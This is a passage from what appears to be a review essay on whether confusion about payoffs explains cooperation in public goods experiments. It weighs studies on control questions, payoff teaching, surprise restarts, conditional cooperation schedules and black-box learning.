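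An own-best question before the game may also suggest to players that they should maximise their earnings. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding that "your actual contribution may be different". Even a payoff question might influence players, because they could anchor on the contributions in its example.

Roux and Thöni (2014), in *Do control questions influence behavior in experiments?*, looked for such effects in a Cournot game, in which players act as firms and choose how much to produce, knowing that the price falls as total output rises. They varied the control question and found no evidence that it affected choices, either in the first round or later. This result is more reassuring about the numbers in examples than about own-best questions in a public goods game, because people playing a firm already expect to pursue profit.

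Excluding players who fail the questions can change the mix of motives among those who remain. Suppose that half of 100 players are selfish and half are kind. Selfish players have good reason to find out which choice earns them the most, and 40 of the 50 do. Kind players plan to give anyway and have less reason to work it out, so only 25 of the 50 do. If the experimenter keeps only those who pass, 38 per cent of the remaining players are kind instead of 50 per cent. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that some of the giving came from confusion, although all of it came from kindness.

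The problem is worse when two versions of a game differ in how many people understand them. Fosgaard and colleagues found that people's willingness to cooperate differed significantly between the give and take versions, but not after they removed people who misunderstood the payoffs. They concluded that the wording mainly affects understanding. This is plausible, and without the test we might have thought that people feel differently about giving and taking. But the wording also affected who passed the test, so the remaining participants in the two versions were no longer comparable, even if the original groups were. Removing people also shrinks the sample, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

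## Teaching the payoffs before play

Experimenters can teach the payoffs by explaining the best choices to some participants, picked at random, and then compare their contributions with everyone else's. Because everyone stays in the sample, this avoids the problem of comparing people who passed a test with people who failed it.

Explaining the payoffs should reduce contributions from selfish people who contribute because they don't realize which choice earns them the most. It should have little effect on people who contribute out of kindness, because they already accept the cost.

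Teaching the payoffs can raise some players' contributions and lower others', so the average can hide the effect. Suppose ten players have 20 tokens each and are so unsure of the payoffs that they all give 10. Five are selfish, and five want the group to earn as much as possible. Once they understand the game, the selfish players give nothing and the others give all 20. The average is still 10, although confusion had changed every player's contribution. Experimenters therefore need to look at the spread of contributions as well as the average.

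### Explaining the best choices

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, ran this test with 93 undergraduates in Munich. They played in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.5. Forty-eight read standard instructions, and the other 45 read the same text with an extra paragraph. It explained that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. It also warned that people who give more than their groupmates earn less than them.

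All the students then answered 16 control questions and saw the correct answers. The experimenters offered about half of each group a bonus for correctly answering one randomly chosen question. The offer made no significant difference to behaviour, so they combined the data from students with and without it.

Next, the students made an unconditional contribution and filled in a contribution schedule. Finally, they played ten rounds in fixed groups and predicted their groupmates' average contribution in each round.

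| | Standard instructions | Best choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| Control questions answered correctly | 75% | 81% |
| Unconditional contribution, tokens | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 29 of 48 | 30 of 45 |
| Free riders | 6 of 48 | 8 of 45 |
| Other schedules | 13 of 48 | 7 of 45 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds, tokens | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Average prediction of others' contributions, tokens | 10.7 | 8.3 |

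None of these differences was significant. The conditional cooperators' schedules were about equally steep in both groups, and contributions fell at a similar rate over the ten rounds. Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion about the best choices is unlikely to explain why people cooperate in these games.

People seem to contribute even when they know that giving nothing would earn them the most. The best evidence is that students who read the extra paragraph, which told them this, still made an unconditional contribution of 40 per cent of their tokens. They made this decision only once, so they could not have been giving to encourage the same group to contribute in later rounds.

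But some of these students may not have taken in the paragraph. They still got about a fifth of the control questions wrong, and did not do significantly better than students who had never seen it. Perhaps most students in both groups already understood the game, in which case the result is evidence against confusion. Or perhaps they learned little from the paragraph, as with the long instructions in Isler and colleagues' experiment, and we can learn much less from the result. The standard group may also have learned some of what was in the paragraph from the control questions, since everyone saw the correct answers before deciding.

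The schedules are slight evidence that the paragraph did clarify the game. If it helped selfish people see that they should give nothing, and reciprocators see what matching would cost and achieve, there should be more free riders and conditional cooperators and fewer schedules of other kinds. All three shares changed in that direction, but the changes are small enough to be chance.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

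Granulo and colleagues calculated the smallest effect their experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. For unconditional contributions it was 3.8 tokens, equivalent to a fall from 9.2 to 5.4. The actual difference was 1.2 tokens. From their published averages and spreads, we calculate that the data are consistent with anything from a 42 per cent cut in contributions to a 16 per cent rise.

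In the early experiments with computer groupmates, confusion accounted for a little over half of all giving. If the extra paragraph had eliminated that much giving, contributions would have fallen by at least 4.6 tokens, and an experiment of this size would have detected it about nine times in ten. If it had eliminated only half of the confused giving, contributions would have fallen by about 2.3 tokens, which the experiment would have missed more often than not. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that explaining the payoffs eliminates half of all giving, but a smaller effect remains possible. Reliably detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 200 people in each group.

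This comparison also assumes that confused people would give nothing if they understood the game. Some may be kind and would give as much or more, as in the example of the ten players. Confusion could then account for a large share of giving even if teaching had little effect on the total.

The ten-round game is a weaker test. It included only 31 groups, and the data are consistent with anything from a cut of about 60 per cent in contributions to a rise of about a quarter. Selfish students may also give strategically in fixed groups, even if they understand the game. Granulo and colleagues acknowledge that giving nothing is clearly the best choice in the repeated game only if everyone knows that everyone else understands this too. They thought reading the instructions aloud might have achieved this.

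The statistical model can detect a smaller effect in the ten-round game, 1.6 tokens, when it controls for each student's predictions and contribution schedule. But the paragraph explaining the payoffs may have changed those predictions. Students who had read it expected their groupmates to give 2.4 tokens less, perhaps because they thought others had learned to keep their money. In the model, students who expected one token less from others gave about 0.65 tokens less themselves. Lower expectations could therefore account for about 1.5 tokens of the 1.7-token difference between the two groups' contributions, and the model doesn't count that part as an effect of teaching because it holds predictions fixed.

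If that is what happened, teaching could reduce contributions even if every contributor were a well-informed reciprocator, because it might make them more pessimistic about the others. A fall in giving after an explanation would therefore not prove that the givers had been confused. The unconditional contribution has the same problem, since students had to guess what their groupmates would give. The schedules avoid it by stating what the others give, and the paragraph had no significant effect on them.

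### Adding context and payoff tables

Cotten and colleagues thought that the neutral wording of standard instructions was partly responsible for players' confusion. Few people in their focus group worked out the dominant strategy by reading the instructions, but the researchers believed that people recognise conflicts between their own interest and the group's in everyday life. They proposed telling players plainly that the experiment is about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing is perfectly reasonable.

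A 2005 experiment involved students in two sections of an environmental economics course at the University of Tennessee. The instructions compared the decision to being asked to give money to a cause, and added that "it is okay for you to contribute nothing". They did not say which choice would earn a player the most. Each student had ten tokens a round, and the experimenter multiplied the total contribution by five and divided it equally among everyone in the room.

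After reading the instructions, 22 of the 25 students wrote down the dominant strategy correctly. Contributions still started at about 50 per cent of the endowment and fell only to about 40 per cent by the tenth round.

Cotten and colleagues emphasized the slow decline in contributions, which they expected because the class had few confused players to copy the others. But the starting level is a problem for their wider argument. If ignorance of the dominant strategy produced half of the contributions in ordinary games, contributions in a class where 88 per cent of students knew the strategy should have started well below 50 per cent. Instead, they started in the middle of the usual range for first rounds.

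Cotten and colleagues noted that the context may have made the students more generous while making them less confused, so the two changes could have cancelled each other out. The setting may have encouraged generosity too, because the students played with classmates and wrote their names on their record sheets. The experimenter paid only four people, chosen at random, at four cents a token. If the two sections were about the same size, m was about 0.4 and a contributed token cost a student at most 2.4 cents. The pilot also had no comparison class with ordinary instructions, so it shows only that giving can be high even when knowledge of the best choice is widespread.

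Cotten and colleagues also suggested giving players a table of their payoffs, citing work by Oxoby and Spraggon. Spraggon and Oxoby (2010), in *Ambient-Based Policy Instruments*, tested such a table in a game about pollution. A regulator who can measure the total pollution in a lake, but not each firm's share, can make every firm's payments depend on the total. The regulator sets the payments so that each firm does best for itself by polluting the amount that is best for society. When Spraggon and Oxoby gave players a payoff table and a recommendation that explained how to weigh up each extra unit, players chose the socially best amount more often, which the researchers attributed to fewer errors.

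In such a game, the same choice is best for the player and for society, so the improvement is not a sign of greater kindness. It suggests that people make mistakes when their pay depends on a group total and that clearer information can correct some of those mistakes, although players may also have followed the recommendation without understanding it. The experiment did not measure how much a table would reduce giving in a public goods game, where the best choice for the player conflicts with the best choice for society. Yamakawa and colleagues' players had a full payoff table and gave computers almost nothing, but the study had no comparison group without a table.

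### A quiz that players have to pass

Wang and colleagues required participants to answer ten control questions about the payoffs correctly before playing, and gave them feedback on their answers. Their two experiments adapted the 2016 study by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, which had found the usual mix of contributor types among people playing with computers.

The experimenters then measured how many people still misunderstood the game. They asked participants which contribution would earn them the most, and reminded them that their actual contribution could be different. Only 2.5 per cent answered incorrectly in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second. The experimenters thought earlier researchers had failed to separate what people know from what they choose to do, and Shandong University's *Professor Li Jianbiao's Research Group Makes New Progress in Resolving Cooperative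 Confusion* (2025) describes this separation as the main innovation of their measure.

Wang and colleagues also found that participants gave more to people than to computers, and that the mix of free riders, conditional cooperators and other types differed between the two settings. They concluded that social preferences largely determine how much people contribute when playing with others, and that economists can continue to infer people's motives from their choices.

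As in the earlier experiments, the difference between what players contributed with human and with computer groupmates is evidence of some kindness, and here we can be more confident that the players knew how to calculate their earnings. But the paper's title, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, is a much stronger claim, which two groups of critics challenged in the same journal in 2024.

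### Two questions about the same fact

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues also asked the comprehension question from the 2016 study. Strømland and colleagues pointed out that the 74 per cent who got it wrong had all passed the quiz.

| | Wang and colleagues' question | The 2016 study's question |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A game played once | "Any one particular round" |
| What the others give | 30 units in total | Not stated |
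| Player's aim | To maximise their own benefit | To maximise their earnings |
| What the player must say | How much to contribute | Whether the best amount depends on what the others contribute |
| Correct answer | Zero | No |
| Wrong answers in the second experiment | 4% | 74% |

With 72 participants, the percentages correspond to three wrong answers to the first question and 53 to the second. So at least 50 people must have said both that they should give nothing when the others give 30 units and that their best contribution depends on what the others give.

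Wang and colleagues argued that the 2016 question was "not directly relevant to the misunderstanding of the game". Strømland and colleagues replied that someone who understands the game should get both questions right. Logically, they are right, because a player who knows that giving nothing is best whatever the others do also knows that the best amount does not depend on what the others give. We still need to know what kind of mistake the 50 people made, and whether it would lead them to contribute more.

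Participants who passed Wang and colleagues' question are unlikely to have made the ordinary assurance-game mistake of thinking they should give when others give, unless they had merely memorised the answer. People who make that mistake would have named a positive amount when told that the others had given 30 units. Wang and colleagues' question is better in this respect than Cotten and colleagues', which people who make the mistake can pass because it did not say what the others would give.

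However, after ten questions with feedback, participants may have memorised "zero" as the right answer to a question about maximising their own earnings, without learning why. Answering the 2016 question requires the general rule behind that answer. Training usually looks more effective when the test resembles it.

Strømland and colleagues' own explanation is that players believe they can influence the others within the round, a belief that Wang and colleagues' question cannot detect. People might believe this if they think group members decide one after another, so that a generous first contribution leads the rest to give more.

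Some people may also have misread the 2016 question. A player's earnings depend on what the others contribute, but the best contribution does not, and a hurried reader could confuse the two. Others might have taken "should" to refer to what is fair and answered as conditional cooperators, so they would look confused even though they understood the payoffs. Experimenters could check by asking for the best contribution when the others give nothing, a moderate amount and everything. Anyone who answers "zero" each time knows the dominant strategy, even if they said that it "depends".

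Wang and colleagues checked whether people who failed the 2016 question behaved differently, and found no significant relationship between people's answers and their type of contribution schedule. Strømland and colleagues objected that 72 people were too few for this test. With 19 people answering correctly and 53 incorrectly, by our calculation the share of a common type, such as conditional cooperators, would have to differ by about 37 percentage points between the two groups for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Fosgaard and colleagues' experiment had 2,042 people, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points, and the mix of types did depend on whether people understood the game. But it used a different test of understanding, so we cannot tell from it whether failing the 2016 question makes people contribute more.

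### Training without a comparison group

Wang and colleagues attributed the low rate of confusion to their ten questions and the feedback, and blamed inadequate instruction for the confusion in earlier experiments. Fosgaard and Wengström objected that everyone in these experiments received the training, so there was no comparison group with the fewer questions and more limited feedback of earlier studies. Without one, the low rate could also come from the participants or from how the experimenters asked about understanding.

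Granulo and colleagues did make such a comparison, though they tested a different kind of teaching. They found no significant fall in giving, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that people contribute even when they know the payoffs. But they also found no significant improvement in answers to the control questions, so we can't assume that instruction removes confusion.

Fosgaard and Wengström's other main objection was that participants gave substantial amounts to computers, which is puzzling if almost everyone understood the game, because nobody benefited from these gifts. Wang and colleagues attributed the gifts to social norms, which people might keep following after training in the payoffs. If so, some of the trained participants' giving to people may be automatic too.

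Wang, Li and colleagues replied to both letters. In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024), they held that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. They took the same view in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), and rejected confusion as an explanation of cooperative behaviour in its subtitle.

Minimising confusion is good advice for anyone who wants to measure kindness, and Wang and colleagues' critics have no reason to disagree. But confusion may still explain some contributions in experiments with less careful instructions. If it had no effect on contributions, there would be little need to minimise it. Many of the experiments in this dispute gave players a few worked examples and some payoff questions, so Wang and colleagues' results for heavily trained participants don't show what those players understood.

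*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, published later in 2024, cites Wang and colleagues' paper in arguing that confusion did not drive its own participants' choices. The citation offers little support for that claim, because those participants had not gone through the training Wang and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues showed that people who can name the most profitable response to a given contribution still give, and give more to people than to machines. Their critics showed that most of these people could not state the rule behind that response, or did not recognise it when asked. Neither side has measured how much of the giving depends on not knowing the rule.

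An experiment could test whether training removes confusion by randomly assigning people to training or no training, and to human or computer groupmates. If it does, training should reduce giving to computers. If training reduces giving to people by the same amount, the lost giving was probably error, and the remaining giving is a better measure of kindness. In 2005, Cotten and colleagues suggested testing improved instructions with computer groupmates. Granulo and colleagues called for a similar experiment in which players would receive different amounts of information about how the computers choose.

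## Restarts and beliefs as explanations of the decline over rounds

Contributions may fall over ten rounds because players work out the payoffs, but they could also fall because players who understood the payoffs all along learn how much others give. Suppose most players are willing to give as long as others do. After round one, they see that the group account holds less than they had hoped, so they give less in round two. That disappoints the others, who cut their own contributions in round three.

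Economists have looked for evidence of this by restarting the game without warning and by asking players what they expect others to give.

### Partners, strangers and a surprise restart

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, compared fixed and shuffled groups to test two explanations of the decline, learning and strategic giving.

Seventy students at the University of Michigan played in groups of five, with 50 tokens a round and m at 0.5. Thirty of them, the partners, stayed in the same group for ten rounds. The other 40, the strangers, changed groups after every round.

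| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' average gift, tokens | 24.1 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| Strangers' average gift, tokens | 25.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 12.2 |
| Partners giving nothing | 17% | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Strangers giving nothing | 15% | 15% | 25% | 43% |

Strangers gave more than partners in all ten rounds, although only partners could gain by giving strategically. Learning doesn't easily explain the gap in the last round either. Both groups had played the game equally often by then, so partners would have had to learn much faster than strangers, which Andreoni thought few people would believe. Nine of the 30 partners still gave something in round ten. Five of these nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they had apparently understood that they could keep everything.

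In the second of the two runs, with 15 partners and 20 strangers, Andreoni told players after round ten that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. The budget ran out after three, and Andreoni advised other experimenters not to mislead people in this way. The strangers' average gift rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 by round 13. The partners' average in round 11 was within 0.2 tokens of their average in round one, and six of the 15 gave exactly the same amount in both rounds. The partners' giving in rounds 12 and 13 stayed close to its level in rounds two and three.

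Players who have learned that keeping a token always earns more should not forget it when the experimenter announces more rounds. If learning alone had caused the decline, contributions in round 11 should have been about the same as in round 10. Andreoni concluded that most players had probably understood the incentives from the start.

The restart is good evidence against learning alone, but not against learning combined with strategy. A selfish partner has no reason to give in round 10 but may have one again in round 11, with ten more rounds to come. Partners' contributions also recovered much more than strangers' did, as we would expect if some partners were giving strategically. Andreoni acknowledged that players might know the best choice for a single round without having worked out what it implies for a series of rounds, in which case giving after a restart could be rational. Andreoni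 doubted that experience would teach players these implications, because Selten and Stoecker had found restart effects even after people had played 25 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Only three groups of partners restarted, so one unusually cooperative group could have made a large difference.

### Restarts with hidden contributions and with computers

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the jump in giving after a surprise restart and then tested it under two other conditions. The jump disappeared when players could not see one another's cooperation and so could not influence their groupmates. It still occurred when players knew that their groupmates were computers programmed to repeat decisions made by people. Burton-Chellew attributed the restart effect to a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs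 about the payoffs, not to altruism.

The result with hidden contributions fits both selfish strategy and a kinder motive. Someone who wants the group to cooperate again may give generously in round 11 to show good faith, which is pointless if nobody can see it. The result does count against the idea that a restart puts people in a more generous mood. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, suggest that landmarks such as the start of a new week may create a sense of a new beginning. If that feeling were enough to revive giving, giving should also have revived when contributions were hidden.

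Neither kindness nor a selfish strategy by someone who understands the situation can easily explain the jump with computers, because the computers gain nothing and do not react. One explanation that fits both conditions is that many players think giving will encourage their groupmates to give, which may be true of people, and that they apply this belief to computers without thinking. When contributions are hidden, even a confused player can see that this won't work.

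In the preprint of the paper, Burton-Chellew also described computers whose contributions made players give more towards the end of the game instead of less. People who were steadily learning that giving does not pay should have given less whatever the computers did, so many players must have been following their groupmates.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. The restart effect is a jump in contributions between rounds 10 and 11, which neither pure altruism nor warm glow predicts, because a token costs the same and helps the others as much in both rounds. Even if altruism does not cause the jump, it may still cause some of the giving before and after.

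### Restarts among borrowers in Sierra Leone

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found restart effects among people who had good reason to understand the stakes. They followed 1,589 groups of borrowers, typically of five people, for up to five years. Each group repaid a shared loan in monthly instalments, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. Members could therefore pay less than their share and hope the others would make up the difference.

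Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan and rose by 4.24 points when the next one began. The decline was faster with each new loan. Sabin and colleagues argued that learning should build up over the years instead of reversing at every restart. They also doubted that the decline was strategic, because someone who planned to default would do best to stop paying at once, and there was no fixed last loan.

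Sabin and colleagues concluded from 73 interviews that motivation wears out. Borrowers described other members as "relaxed" or "tired of paying". This explanation differs from disappointment, although the researchers thought that noticing others slacken may have further discouraged those still paying.

These restarts show that cooperation can fall and recover without anyone misunderstanding the payoffs, but the situation differs from the laboratory game in two ways. Paying can be in a borrower's own interest, since one payment may decide whether the group keeps its credit. The lender's staff also reminded groups of their obligations before each new loan, so the reminders may have mattered more than the restart itself.

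### Frustrated attempts at kindness

Andreoni's 1988 experiment did not explain the decline. After the 1995 experiment that paid some players by rank, Andreoni suggested that contributions fell because people who understood the game had tried to be kind and given up.

Between rounds one and five, the share of givers fell from 65 to 20 per cent among Rank players, but only from 80 to 75 per cent in the ordinary game. If confusion cleared up equally fast in both, most of the people still giving in round five of the ordinary game were kind, and disappointment could explain why many of them stopped later.

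But paying players by rank may have made the best choice easier to see, in which case contributions could have fallen later because players were no longer confused. Andreoni also did not ask players what they expected from others, so it was a guess that they stopped contributing out of disappointment.

### How partial matching makes contributions fall

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010), Fischbacher and Gächter measured expectations directly. In their experiment, 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. Each student filled in a contribution schedule and played ten rounds in shuffled groups. In every round, students estimated the average contribution of their three groupmates and earned a little extra if they were accurate.

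The experimenters could then predict each contribution. If a student expected the others to give 10 tokens and had written 6 in the row for 10, the prediction was 6. The predictions should fall along with contributions if students gave less because they expected less from others, but become inaccurate if students gave less because they had changed their minds about the payoffs.

By the usual definitions, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. Most conditional cooperators matched others only partly. Averaged over all the students, the schedules came close to this rule:

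contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × the others' average contribution

The average student would thus give about 5 tokens if the others gave 10.

Partial matching is enough to make contributions fall. Suppose everyone gives 50 per cent of their endowment in the first round and 90 per cent of the previous round's average in each later round. Contributions fall to 45 per cent in round two, 40.5 per cent in round three and about 19 per cent (50 × 0.9⁹) in round ten. If everyone gives 80 per cent of the previous average, contributions fall much faster.

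| Round | Everyone gives 90% of the last average | Everyone gives 80% of the last average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 26% |
| 7 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |

Nobody in this example learns anything about the payoffs or is completely selfish. The second column would be the same if a fifth of the players gave nothing after round one and the rest matched the last average exactly. Fischbacher and Gächter similarly found that giving every simulated player the same average schedule produced nearly the same decline as using the students' own schedules. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions can fall without them.

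The students' expectations were roughly a weighted average of what their groupmates had just given (weighted 42 per cent) and what they had expected before (57 per cent). Expectations therefore lag behind contributions, which slows the decline. If players start at 50 per cent, give 80 per cent of what they expect and revise their expectations with about these weights, we calculate that they still give about 23 per cent in round ten, compared with 7 per cent if they expect each round to repeat the last.

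### How well the model predicts actual play

To see what drove the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds, starting from the students' actual contributions and expectations in round one. When every simulated player contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, so expectations did not fall unless contributions fell first. When the simulation used the students' real schedules but players expected each round to repeat the previous one, contributions fell too fast. When it used both the real schedules and the students' real way of forming expectations, it followed actual contributions closely in all six sessions, without significantly over- or underpredicting them.

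The fit is weaker for individuals, with a correlation of 0.46 between simulated and actual contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter also estimated the rules for contributions and expectations from the same ten rounds they simulated, so some agreement between the simulated and actual averages was to be expected.

The schedules alone predicted contributions poorly. If students had followed them, each extra token the schedules predicted would have gone with one more token given, and expectations would have had no further effect. Instead, each extra token predicted went with only 0.24 more tokens given, while each extra token students expected from the others went with 0.67 more. Students gave more than their schedules predicted. Fischbacher and Gächter suggested that some were trying to raise everyone's expectations, even in shuffled groups.

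Another explanation is that people's own choices shape what they expect of others, as Dawes and his colleagues argued. A student who had already decided to give 12 tokens may have guessed that others would do the same, in which case the decision caused the expectation rather than the other way round.

The schedules became better predictors in the second half of the game. Among students whose schedules fitted one of the usual types, the weight on the schedule rose from 0.39 in the first five rounds to 0.61 in the last five, and the weight on expectations fell. Since most schedules lie below full matching, this change alone reduces contributions. Perhaps students were gradually learning to do what they had wanted to do all along, a kind of learning the model leaves out.

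### Why confused players fit the model too

The model describes how contributions follow expectations, but doesn't explain why. Players who copy others because they are confused, or who mistake the game for an assurance game, would produce the same decline as imperfect reciprocators if they reduced their contributions a little to be safe.

Cotten and colleagues therefore treat Fischbacher and Gächter's 2004 estimate, that confusion accounts for at most 17.5 per cent of contributions, as a lower bound. The later paper has the same weakness, because it calls only those students "confused" whose schedules fitted no type, 10 per cent of the total.

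Disappointment also cannot easily explain why contributions fell when people played with computers in Houser and Kurzban's experiment, since a computer's low contribution is not a sign of ill will. Disappointment may still explain part of the decline when people play with each other, but we cannot infer that from the decline alone.

### Whether the schedules themselves change

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation also requires people's schedules to stay the same while their expectations fall. They checked this by having participants in half of the sessions fill in the schedules before the ten rounds and the rest afterwards, and found no significant difference. There were 14 free riders among those who filled in the schedules first and 18 among those who played first. With about 70 people in each group, ten rounds of play could have raised the share of free riders by as much as 20 points.

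Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had 134 students in Trento play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with a random partner each time. Players could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens to their partner, who received three times the amount. In every round, before learning whether they would move first or second, players chose a first transfer and a new schedule of responses to the three transfers a partner might make.

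In the first round, 67 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, but only 26 per cent kept the same set of responses for all ten rounds. Of those who started by returning nothing whatever the partner did, 77 per cent were still mostly returning nothing in the last five rounds, while only 30 per cent of those who started by matching their partner exactly were still mostly matching. Many conditional cooperators switched to returning nothing, and almost nobody switched the other way.

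Falling expectations should not cause such switches, because the form specifies the transfer to which each response applies. Yet students who expected more cooperation were more likely to be conditional cooperators. But expectations explain only part of the change, because after allowing for them, students still became about 17 per cent less likely in each round to choose a conditionally cooperative strategy.

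Reciprocity could still explain the decline if people respond to their partners' characters as well as to their transfers. Someone who discovers that many others would exploit a generous first move may stop rewarding generosity. Andreozzi and colleagues tested this by showing some first movers all of their partner's responses, including those to transfers they had not made. This information should have made conditional cooperation decline faster, but the decline was much the same. They took this as a sign that learning about the game mattered more, although they could not rule out reputation effects, since players could meet again by chance.

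They also pointed out that confused people do not always choose at random. The growing number of students who returned nothing came largely from those who had started as perfect reciprocators, whom most experimenters would never suspect of confusion. If confused people always chose at random, the increase would have come from students with erratic schedules.

The contrast with Zurich may come from the method. Students who answer the same questions after seeing ten sets of results have more chances to reconsider than students who answer once. But individuals also changed in earlier experiments that reported a stable mix of types. Andreozzi and colleagues note that almost two thirds of participants changed type at least once in one five-round experiment, and nearly half did in another that tested people three times over five months.

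After each round, the students in Trento saw their partner's choice and their own earnings, so their switches could be a reaction to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin make the same criticism of most repeated public goods experiments, in which players see the same information whether they are disappointed in others or learning what pays.

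## Learning from payoffs as an explanation of the decline over rounds

Players can learn to give less without understanding the game or reacting to others. They only need to notice whether they earned more or less after changing their contribution, and adjust accordingly. Researchers call this payoff-based learning. In an ordinary game, payoff-based learning is hard to distinguish from disappointment with others, because a player whose groupmates give less also earns less. Experimenters have therefore hidden some of the information players usually get, to find out which information makes contributions fall.

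### How the learning rule works

*Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Goods Games* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2009) gives a simple version of the rule. The player compares the last two rounds to see which contribution earned more, then picks a random number on that contribution's side of the midpoint between the two. If the two contributions or the two earnings were equal, the player has learned nothing and picks any number.

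Suppose m is 0.4 and a player in a group of four has 20 tokens each round. The player gives 14 tokens in round one and 6 in round two.

| | Player gives | Other three give in total | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 14 | 30 | 23.6 |
| Round two, if the others give the same | 6 | 30 | 28.4 |
| Round two, if the others give much less | 6 | 12 | 21.2 |

If a player cuts their contribution from 14 to 6 and the others give the same in both rounds, the player earns 4.8 more after the cut. The midpoint between 14 and 6 is 10, so the next contribution is somewhere between 0 and 10, or 5 on average. But if the others' total falls from 30 to 12, the player earns less after the cut, wrongly concludes that giving more raises earnings, and next gives between 10 and 20.

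Giving one token less always adds 0.6 to a player's own earnings, while each token the others hold back takes away 0.4. Changes in what the others give can therefore hide the benefit of giving less in any one round. Over many rounds, though, players will usually earn more after cutting their contributions than after raising them, so contributions drift downwards. This can happen even if no player cares about fairness or knows that there are other players.

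### Playing the game without knowing it

In 2013, Burton-Chellew and West published an experiment in which people played a public goods game without knowing it. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the design and analyses the choices of the 236 participants. In each round, players could keep their 40 coins or put some into a virtual "black box", which gave back an uncertain number of coins. The box was really the group account of four players, and a computer changed the groups every round. Players saw only their own contributions and earnings. They also played versions in which they knew the rules.

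With m at 0.4, contributions to the black box were much like those in the ordinary game. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) reports that both began at around 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent by the last round, when most players in each version gave nothing and about 4 per cent gave everything. Burton-Chellew and West argued that researchers could reject self-interest as an explanation of the ordinary game only if they assumed that players understood it perfectly and that the similar results were a coincidence.

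Nax and colleagues checked whether individual players were learning from their earnings. In the black box, players repeated their last contribution 23 per cent of the time after their earnings had fallen and 33 per cent of the time otherwise. When they changed it, they made larger changes after a fall in earnings. They were also more likely to reverse direction after a fall. Players who had just raised their contribution cut it by 6.5 coins on average if their earnings had fallen, and by 1.6 coins otherwise.

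Nax and colleagues found most of these patterns in the ordinary game too, and took this as a sign that people still learn from payoffs when they know the rules. But a reciprocator would produce some of the same patterns, since falling earnings often mean that groupmates have given less. Learners and reciprocators differ most clearly after a player gives less and still earns less, when a learner should give more and a reciprocator should cut again. In the black box, players who had cut their contribution gave about 3 coins more in the next round if their earnings had fallen than if they had not. When players knew the rules, this difference was only half a coin and could easily be chance. We would expect this from a mixture of learners and reciprocators, but it could also mean that people who know the rules learn in other ways.

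### Why two similar experiments disagreed

Bayer and colleagues also hid the rules in their number game. At the University of Adelaide, 60 students chose a number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds and then played an ordinary public goods game, while another 36 played only the ordinary game. The numbers chosen fell from 53 to 36 per cent of the maximum, and contributions in the ordinary game fell from 58 to 17 per cent. In the 2013 article based on this work, Bayer and colleagues concluded that simple learning cannot produce the usual decline.

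Contributions in the ordinary games ended at nearly the same level in the two experiments, so the disagreement comes mainly from the games with hidden rules. Both used groups of four and an m of 0.4, but players had different information.

| | Burton-Chellew and West's black box | Bayer and colleagues' number game |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | How many of 40 coins to put in a box, keeping the rest | Which number to choose from 0 to 20 |
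| What players read about the payoffs | The function stays the same but has a random part | Other factors may change from round to round |
| Groups | New every round | The same throughout |
| First to last round | 40–50% to about 15% | 53% to 36% |

People facing the black box knew that any coins they kept were safe. Their instructions also mentioned that the box might pay out even if they put nothing in, which is a useful hint to a selfish player. People choosing a number had no reason to think a low one was better. They also had less reason to trust past results, because they had read that conditions might change. These differences could explain why people choosing a number learned more slowly, though the regrouping may also have mattered.

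Neither situation is quite like that of a confused player in an ordinary game, who has read an explanation of the payoffs and misunderstood part of it. Such a player might learn faster than someone who knows nothing, which is why Bayer and colleagues called their estimate that learning accounts for 41 per cent of the decline a lower bound. Results from the black box suggest that learning could explain nearly all of it. The estimate depends heavily on how much the experimenter tells people who are supposed to be ignorant.

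Burton-Chellew and West compared average contributions, while Bayer and colleagues also asked whether individuals responded to their groupmates. In the ordinary game, a player gave about a third of a token more for each extra token the others had given on average in the previous round. In the number game there was no such link. By a simpler test, 32 of the 60 students followed their groupmates' contributions in the ordinary game and four did so in the number game.

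This shows that people learning blindly from their earnings do not accidentally look like conditional cooperators. But students in the number game could not see what the others gave, so they could not copy them or make the assurance-game mistake. Bayer and colleagues deliberately studied only one kind of confusion, which they called ignorance, and their results do not rule out the others.

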